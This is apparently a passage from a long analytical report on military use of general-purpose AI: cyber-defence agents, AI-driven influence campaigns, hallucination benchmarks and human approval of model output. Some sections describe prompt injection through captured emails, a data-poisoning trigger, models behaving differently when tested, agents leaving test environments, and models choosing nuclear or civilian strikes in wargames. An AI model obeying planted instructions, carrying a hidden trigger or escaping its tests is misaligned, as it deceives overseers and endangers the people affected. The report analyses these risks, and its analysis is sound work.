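A defender has to fix a software flaw on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. If a force with 10,000 computers updates 99% of them overnight, 100 remain vulnerable. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. That is difficult for military equipment, which may need tests and a new approval before anyone can change its software. Wealthy, well-organised defenders probably gain from AI, while those with old equipment and poor records may lose.

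The US Army began building defensive AI agents in April 2026. Its Task Force Lexington has planned a protection team of agents, which train in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. People check the agents' work, and Eubank, the Army's cyber chief, says none has strayed so far. In August he told DefenseScoop that the Army had not let any agent "assume risk" by itself (*Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*).

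Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November that an AI agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. MeriTalk didn't describe the workflow, specify whether it was defensive or mention any check of the results. If an officer had to verify the output, the saving would be less than 85 hours.

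A second project, Griffin, is meant to let agents respond to an attack without waiting for a person. It grew out of an exercise in which the Army asked 14 companies how they would handle thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says an existing monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90% of the time.

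Without knowing the rate of false alarms, we can't judge from the 90% whether an agent should act on the system's warnings. On a network with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, the system would catch nine. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its warnings would be real. A person can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent that automatically disconnects each suspicious computer could cause the disruption the enemy wants, for example by cutting off a supply headquarters in the middle of an offensive. An agent could investigate each warning before acting, which would remove many of the false alarms but use up some of the time Griffin is supposed to save.

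## Can it win an information campaign?

Unlike a cyber operation, which attacks computers, an influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort to change what a population or an enemy force believes or does. The organisers have to produce content, get people to see it, change their beliefs and then change their behaviour. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Fake accounts can post a million messages that nobody reads, and a soldier can believe a false story and still fight as hard as before.

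| Step | What would show success | Evidence for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | More items, in more languages, of the same quality | Strong, from real operations |
| Getting it seen | Views by real people | Mixed: most fake networks reach few people, some war videos reach millions |
| Changing beliefs | A shift compared with a control group | Strong in paid experiments, hardly any from real campaigns |
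| Changing behaviour | People act differently | Small acts in experiments, nothing measured in a war |

### Producing content

During the 2016 US election campaign, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per employee. A language model can write 1,000 short posts in a few hours.

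The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began rewriting them with an OpenAI model, and revealed this by accidentally publishing some of the model's notes. Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the busiest earlier months, and the articles covered a wider range of topics.

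The articles were about as persuasive as before. Wack and colleagues tested articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it, on 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older set did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible with either set.

Other things may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time, such as its staff or budget. The site's best-known success was a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted and the rewritten news as a backdrop that made the site look real, so the model may have written mostly the backdrop rather than the yacht story.

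Some newer operations spread their output over more sites and languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. The agency changed its political line, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Three Iranian state-aligned operations used Claude to plan campaigns, invent personas and turn government bulletins into posts in six languages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese, including some opposing new American data centres.

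### Getting people to see it

Most of the French network's articles got little visible response from real readers. Anthropic placed the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The Iranian operations reached the third category because channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards distributed their content. CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts also saw few real users sharing the fake news sites of Doppelganger, a large Russian operation that experimented with AI.

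The Russian state media outlets Sputnik and RT already have audiences. Anthropic found that their staff used Claude to write articles and broadcast scripts. One Telegram post matching this text had about 2,000 views, and other text went on air.

These cases may make AI campaigns look weaker than they are. A company mainly catches people who use its own model, and often stops them early. It can't see the prompts of a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

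Leaked documents on GoLaxy, a Chinese company, show how ambitious such systems have become. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes 399 pages about a system called GoPro and traces the company to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record reports that the system collects data on people, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas that can be tailored to a single target. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) concludes that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

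None of this shows that the campaigns worked. According to the New York Times report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it is unclear how effective they were or whether the technology could do everything GoLaxy promised. A company has reason to exaggerate in its sales material. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any election work. One alleged campaign, which tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169*), dates from 2020, before today's chatbots existed.

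### Images and video from the Iran war

AI-made content reached far more people during the 2026 war against Iran. The New York Times counted more than 110 different fake images and videos in the first two weeks, with a combined audience of millions, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. BBC Verify found hundreds of millions of views for the fakes it examined. Okaz's *كيف تحولت حرب إيران لفرصة ذهبية لتحقيق الأرباح؟* reports that one video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts. But a view may last one second, and one person can account for many views.

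The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the fakes favoured Iran, often by exaggerating the damage its missiles had done. The Iranian government didn't necessarily make most of them. Accounts linked to it shared some, such as a video of a burning tower in Bahrain (WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026)), but many creators just wanted advertising money. The White House openly posted AI-made videos that mixed footage of air strikes with popular video effects, according to Global Times' *GT investigates* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

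Some images reached readers through trusted news outlets. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform, and photo agencies supplied them to German newsrooms. Der Spiegel removed several that were very likely AI-made. Getting one picture into an agency's database can be more effective than running a thousand fake accounts, because editors then distribute the picture.

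Fakes can also help a government deny real events. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, begin with the strike on the school in Minab and argue that every side can use generative AI to create lasting doubt about documented events. A 2024 study of more than 15,000 Americans partly supports this argument. Politicians kept more support when they dismissed a scandal as misinformation if the evidence was text, but not if it was video. Such denials may begin to work against video as people learn how easy it is to forge.

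### Changing beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a paper in Science, tested what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive chat.

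A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and a chat with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than its text. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which casts doubt on the value of detailed psychological profiles like GoLaxy's. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, so an armed force wouldn't need a frontier model.

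The most persuasive settings also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims seems to matter most for persuasion, and models that make many claims also get more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people.

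*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The skilled people included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

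| Persuader | Number | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

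Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This fading matters less if a campaign's effect needs to last only a few days, for example to make people panic before an attack.

The participants also differed from a wartime public in ways that probably favoured the AI. They were paid, had agreed to take part and stayed for a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 attitude experiments. They discussed British policies, not whether their country should surrender. Someone whose city is being bombed has stronger feelings about the enemy, hears from family and friends all day, and may face punishment for changing sides. They may also suspect that a stranger who wants to chat about the war works for the enemy. But fear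 and a lack of news could make people readier to believe a rumour, which the experiments didn't test.

### Changing behaviour

People can change their minds without changing what they do, and vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying information helped change attitudes but showed no such benefit for actions.

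In the last of the four experiments that compared AI with skilled people, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. Giving away a few pence is also much easier than deserting or refusing an order.

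Evidence from real campaigns is less impressive. A 2023 study of the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts posted messages and did not hold long personal conversations, so the result doesn't rule out a bigger effect from chatbots. During the Iran war, a Russia-aligned network called Operation Overload spread a fake Israeli intelligence warning for Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors, but nobody has published how many people followed it.

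### Accounts that work together

A single program can coordinate many accounts. It gives each account a name, a history and political views, records what that account has posted, and decides which accounts should reply to each other. In a 2025 case, operators used Claude to run more than 100 personas this way, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*.

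The aim of an information campaign is to make one opinion look as if many people hold it. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Older campaigns posted the same text from many accounts, so platforms could search for the copies. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how a model could reword the message for each account instead.

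The most suggestive field evidence comes from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and a draft paper claimed they changed users' minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The researchers gave up plans to publish after protests over the lack of consent. The result may not carry over to a hostile population, which rarely invites counter-arguments.

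Known political networks have done worse. The French agency had more than 250 commenting accounts but few real readers, and it exposed itself by publishing nearly identical articles on several sites within three minutes. A Turkish company's platform for Malaysia had about 1,000 fake accounts, but Anthropic found no sign that its content had spread to real communities. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of influence. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) quotes X's head of product as claiming that China controls five to ten million accounts on the platform, but that count does not show how much influence they have.

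### Writing web pages for chatbots

A propagandist can also write for chatbots. If enough web pages repeat a false claim, a chatbot may learn it in training or find it when searching the web for an answer. The user then gets the claim from a source they trust, without visiting the propagandist's site.

The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that copy material in dozens of languages and have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

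A later study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of their answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, mostly in answer to narrow questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard had used some leading questions, and it benefits from concern about the problem because it sells data to AI companies. The later study's results are probably closer to what ordinary users encounter.

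However, a war creates many questions that reliable sources haven't covered yet. In the first hours after an explosion, the only pages about it may be false. Planting a false belief through a model's training data is harder, because false pages on a well-known subject compete with many accurate ones. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a rare trigger phrase. The experiment didn't test whether planted documents could change a model's answers about a famous war.

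### Deceiving commanders and discouraging soldiers

Military deception has the narrower aim of getting a few enemy officers to make wrong decisions. A model could write months of consistent emails, radio messages and supply requests for a division that doesn't exist. Whether the reports look independent matters more than how many there are.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance of an attack in the north, or odds of 1 to 4. A report then arrives that would be three times as likely if an attack were coming than if it weren't. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. Three such reports, if independent, would raise the odds to 27 to 4, or 87%. If one enemy program wrote all three, they should count as one report at most, and an officer who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The same applies to software that summarises the reports.

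Fake text also has to match what satellites, radar and scouts can see. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment as well as false radio traffic and double agents. AI makes fake text easier to produce but doesn't supply the physical decoys. A forged video of Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, released in March 2022, was crude, and he quickly denied it. Public evidence is lacking that any commander has changed a plan because of AI-made deception, though armed forces have good reason to keep any successes secret.

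Lowering morale requires reaching soldiers, and hackers can sometimes provide the channel. On the first day of the Iran war, hackers used BadeSaba, an Iranian religious calendar app with five million downloads, to send messages urging the armed forces to lay down their weapons, according to *“AI垃圾宣传时代”，美伊信息战如何过招* (Feng and Liu, 2026), published by Chinese state media. It isn't clear who was responsible or whether AI played any part, and no figures show that soldiers obeyed.

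Older research suggests that messages alone achieve little. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded in 1948 that German soldiers in the Second World War kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to their immediate comrades, and that propaganda had little effect while those groups held together. A model may be more useful for helping soldiers who already want to surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project lets Russian soldiers arrange their surrender by phone or Telegram. A chatbot could answer questions from thousands of them at once about where to go and how prisoners are treated, but a wrong answer about where to cross the lines could get them killed.

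### Detecting campaigns, and American plans

Models can also help find influence operations. Software can group posts that make the same claim in different words or languages, and analysts can then check whether the accounts share a creation date or a server. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to one operator partly because they shared hosting.

Identifying a network of fake accounts isn't enough to stop it if nobody removes the accounts. Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts that researchers linked to Operation Overload, while X took "minimal action", according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. In the United States, the FBI, the State Department and the cyber agency CISA have cut the offices that exchanged warnings with companies (Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025)).

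The US military also wants to run its own campaigns with AI. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a technology wish list in which US Special Operations Command asked for AI agents to influence foreign audiences in real time and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command also wanted to test messages on simulated societies. In a 2024 list, it had asked for realistic fake online personas. These documents show that the military wants such tools, but not that the tools exist or work.

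Earlier American efforts show how hard it is to attract an audience. In 2022 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined covert accounts that promoted US interests abroad. The accounts' average tweet received less than one like. A model could have written more tweets, but the accounts would still have had to find people to read them.

### Is the cost of content the real limit?

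Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and most people saw few of them because they followed mainstream news. Those who did were often looking for stories that fitted their existing views. Reusing old footage also still costs nothing. In October 2026 Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran' includes fake and old* found clips from Lebanon and Gaza mixed with fakes in a video supposedly showing US strikes on Iran.

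A simple calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose a campaign targets a million people and one in a thousand has a full conversation with its AI. If the AI moves these people by 13 points, average opinion across the million moves by 0.013 points. Elite debaters would move it by about 0.008 points. Getting ten times as many people to talk would therefore help much more than replacing elite debaters with AI.

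No government could previously hold a personal conversation with a large part of a population. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would keep 400 people busy for about 73 eight-hour days if they handled them one at a time. AI could hold many at once and, judging by the experiments, persuade people more effectively. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with skilled people, accept that reach may matter more than persuasiveness, but they point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

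On current evidence, the sceptics are right about networks of fake sites and accounts, which have produced a lot of content but had little influence. Their case is weaker for chatbots that people choose to use and trust. An enemy who could change a popular chatbot's answers would reach people who already use it. Seeding web pages is an attempt to change those answers from outside, and so far it seems to work mainly on obscure questions.

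## How often is it wrong, and what happens in war when it is?

Seeding web pages is one way an enemy can make a model give wrong answers. Models also make mistakes without enemy interference, and each cause needs a different remedy.

The best-known failure is hallucination, which happens because a false missile range can fit a sentence as well as the true one. Models also fail when the data no longer resemble their training data. In 2021, Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well until the viewing angle changed. According to Defense One, the program was then right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

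An enemy can cause errors by hiding instructions in text the model will read or by planting false material in its data. A model may also refuse a legitimate request, for example because a question about bomb damage resembles one a terrorist might ask. A refusal causes delay, but at least the user notices it.

### What the HalluLens figures cover

Kane and Chaudhry warned in August 2026 that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions and, when asked about things that don't exist, invent answers up to 94% of the time. Their figures come from *HalluLens* (2025), which tested 13 models, none newer than 2024. The 27% is for Llama-3.1-405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model. The 85% and 94% are for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which were never frontier models and are small enough to run on a good laptop.

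The range also leaves out questions that a model declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, the big Llama model got about 32 right and 12 wrong and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 53 right and 43 wrong. Although GPT-4o answers more questions correctly, Llama is safer for an officer who can look up the answer elsewhere.

Newer models are much better at declining questions they can't answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on facts beyond their knowledge. At least 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer instead of declining, while the small GPT-5 models did so 3% to 4% of the time. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection-research centre HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, a task similar to the one behind the 94%. Frontier models invented a substantial description for at most one name in 200.

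The testing company Artificial Analysis asks 6,000 expert-level questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, after the company removed the questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54. That score and the model's hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59 questions in 100 right and fewer than five wrong.

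Other tasks show less progress. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models answer a series of questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and cite sources for their claims where possible. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports results from a summarising test by the software company Vectara.

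| Task | What counts as an error | Models | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (*HalluLens*) | Wrong answers among those attempted | 13 models from 2024 or earlier | 27–85% |
| Expert questions the model can't answer correctly (Artificial Analysis) | Answering wrongly instead of declining | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| | | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Long answers with sources (Fan and colleagues) | Unsupported claims or invented code | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30% |
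| | | The same without web search | 60% |
| Recommending software (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) | Package doesn't exist | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6–5.0% |
| Summarising a document (CodingFleet) | Summary departs from the document | GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

The summarising rates can't be compared with the lower 1.5% that GPT-4o achieved in 2024, because Vectara has since made the test much harder. A low rate can also be misleading, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it doesn't know. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%).

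The errors in long answers are the most worrying for intelligence work. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search gave a faulty reference for 6% of its claims, but for 52% the cited source didn't support the claim. An officer who only checks that a cited report exists would miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues also found that models guess more readily about obscure things than about invented ones, and an enemy brigade's fuel stock is very obscure. None of these tests used classified material, so the error rates on military networks could be higher or lower.

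### Twenty steps in a row

As in the cyber tests, small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, all 20 steps of a task succeed in 67% of attempts (0.98²⁰).

| Reliability per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Checks can make the agent much more reliable. Suppose software catches nine in ten errors, never rejects correct work, and makes the agent repeat each rejected step until it passes. Reliability per step then rises from 98% to 99.8%, and the agent completes all 20 steps 96% of the time. Without these checks, the agent can also reach 96% if it gets up to three attempts at the whole task and someone can recognise a successful one.

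*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested software that blocks poorly supported answers, using three older OpenAI models. Without the software, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. With it, they hallucinated on 18% to 24%. Adding an instruction to decline when unsure cut this to 4% or less, but the instruction alone made two of the models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

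Retries help less when the failures have a common cause. Suppose an outdated map causes one task in six to fail whatever the agent does, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the others. The overall success rate is again 67%, but three attempts raise it only to 83%, and more attempts cannot raise it further. A new satellite image would help more than a second copy of the model, which would use the same map.

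Models also repeat their own mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. This happens because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Checking an answer in a new conversation removes this cause of repeated errors.

### Planted text and poisoned data

An AI agent that sorts captured emails may read text the enemy wrote to manipulate it. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction to leave out every report about a certain port. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives its orders and the email as one stream of text.

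Developers have made such attacks much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which cut failures by a factor of 18. But an enemy can send a thousand emails, and if each has an independent 0.21% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the tests, and a foreign intelligence service may find other methods.

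When a model is fooled, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only write summaries might leave out a report, while one that can edit a target list might add a hospital. Restricting the agent's permissions therefore limits the damage.

A model that resists planted instructions can still be misled by false information, such as the forged cable about a closed supply route. Poisoning the training data is harder, but the effects could last longer. The trigger in the experiment with 250 planted documents only produced gibberish, but a subtler trigger might go undetected in every test until the enemy used it. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a military model.

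Attackers can also exploit hallucinations. If models often invent the same software package name, an enemy can publish malicious code under that name and wait for a programmer to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that the best of the newer models invented packages about as often as the best model of 2024.

### What is a human approval worth?

Armed forces usually answer these problems by promising that a person will approve each important step. This works only if the person notices the errors. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

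People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore leave a staff officer more prone to automation bias than no training would. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained officers may do better, though they may also be more tired.

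Models can make the problem worse by agreeing with their users. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke warns that senior leaders now have a "yes man" available at all hours. A general who already favours an attack may get a well-written case for it from a model and mistake that for independent support.

The more items an officer has to approve, the less time there is to check each one. An officer who has to approve 300 items in a twelve-hour shift has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, with no breaks. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by Lavender, an Israeli program. They said a check had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. Lavender isn't a general-purpose model, but officers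 using one would face the same time pressure.

People also become worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 16% of the objects when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If officers reviewing 300 proposals a day missed errors at the same rates, they would miss about five of the 30 errors from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about one of the three from a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The more accurate model is still safer, but officers would catch a smaller share of its errors.

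Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, argues in a piece published by the Washington Institute that analysts must know when to question the machine. A headquarters could test whether they do by slipping known errors into the queue, as airport security does with images of weapons. Their approval is a real safeguard if they catch 18 of 20 errors, but if they catch only two, it mainly determines who gets the blame.

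### Models in simulated crises

Questions about what to do in a crisis often have no correct answer, unlike questions about a missile's range, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries to see what the models do.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight countries in a 14-turn war game. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times each in three scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and several built up their weapons even without a war. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

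For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' in many cases, but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

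These models are now several generations old. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers in crises over issues such as territory or regime survival. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

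The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, but no model ever surrendered or chose to make a concession. The models reasoned carefully about deception and about how the opponent saw them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline, so a test without a deadline would have made it look safe.

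*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked at targeting. In 90 runs, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six countries in an air war for 14 turns. They could choose from 30 actions, including strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per run |
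|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 |

With six countries taking three actions a turn, a run contains 252 actions. Choosing at random would hit civilian targets 42 times, so even Llama mostly avoided them. But international law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and a single one is a serious violation even if every other strike is lawful. The models also accepted two thirds more harm to civilians, on average, per strike on a civilian or dual-use target in the last five turns than in the first four. Drinkall points out that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison.

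Critics can object that a model's choices in a war game are weak evidence of how it would advise in a real crisis. The prompt tells the model to play a leader, gives it a menu that includes nuclear weapons and often rewards winning, so the model may escalate because of how the task is set up. In a real crisis, an officer would instead ask for the risks of each option, and a person would decide.

This objection is a strong reason not to read the 95% as the chance of nuclear war, but a weaker reason not to use the games to find faults in the models. Planning projects such as Thunderforge are meant to include simulated wargames, where a model playing the enemy would do much the same job as the models in Payne's games. If it never backs down, planners may wrongly conclude that a real enemy won't either. The effect of the deadline also matters for advice, because real crises have deadlines. A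 more relevant experiment would give models and experienced officers the same staff papers, ask both for written advice, and vary the deadline.

### How often are people wrong?

A fair test compares AI's error rate with that of the staff who would otherwise do the work, but few such figures exist. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's image recognition. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. In the Air Force's planning experiment, by contrast, fewer than half of the human plans were workable.

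People also make errors that a machine would not. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. In 2003, by contrast, operators trusted American Patriot batteries that had misidentified two allied aircraft as threats, and three airmen died. People also sometimes falsify records. Burke cites a 2015 study that found many Army leaders had invented the dates of counselling sessions they never held.

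Even if a model and a staff have the same error rate, many copies of the model may make the same mistake at the same time, where officers would make different ones. The developer can correct the mistake in every copy at once, but only after someone has noticed it.

### What testing would have to show

A useful test would give the model and the staff the same task with the same military data. It would include bad weather, missing reports and an enemy who plants false ones. It would also test an officer working with the model, because the officer may catch the model's errors or add new ones.

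Testers need many cases to rule out rare errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, they need about 300 cases in a row without an error. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each case, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours, or six experts for a month. This covers one task and one model, and testers have to start again with the next version.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists this among the limits of its results and cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In 2026, agents left their test environments, which shows that the tests need strong security.

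Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon lacks the capacity for such work. It has let more suppliers onto its most secret networks without adding enough evaluation staff or equipment to match. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, makes reliable and controllable AI one of its four pillars, but names no office to ensure it and provides no money. It also repeats Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models. In 2025 Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

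The Pentagon argues that delay also harms people. If a tool can warn aircrews in seconds instead of 20 minutes, testing it for six months leaves them with slower warnings during that time. The Pentagon also argues that faults show up faster in daily use than in a laboratory, and that an enemy may not wait. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. But they think rushed testing is self-defeating, because operators who don't know when a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

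The argument for adopting a new tool quickly is convincing when the tool is known to be better than the old method. Suppose a staff gets 6% of its target files wrong. More people die each month if the military delays a model that gets 3% wrong or uses one that gets 9% wrong, and only testing can show beforehand which kind it has. For memos and meeting notes, the Pentagon can reasonably let users find the faults, because they can correct a bad draft, but a missile strike on a school caused by an outdated record can't be undone.

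## Can a company or a government keep these tools from an armed force?

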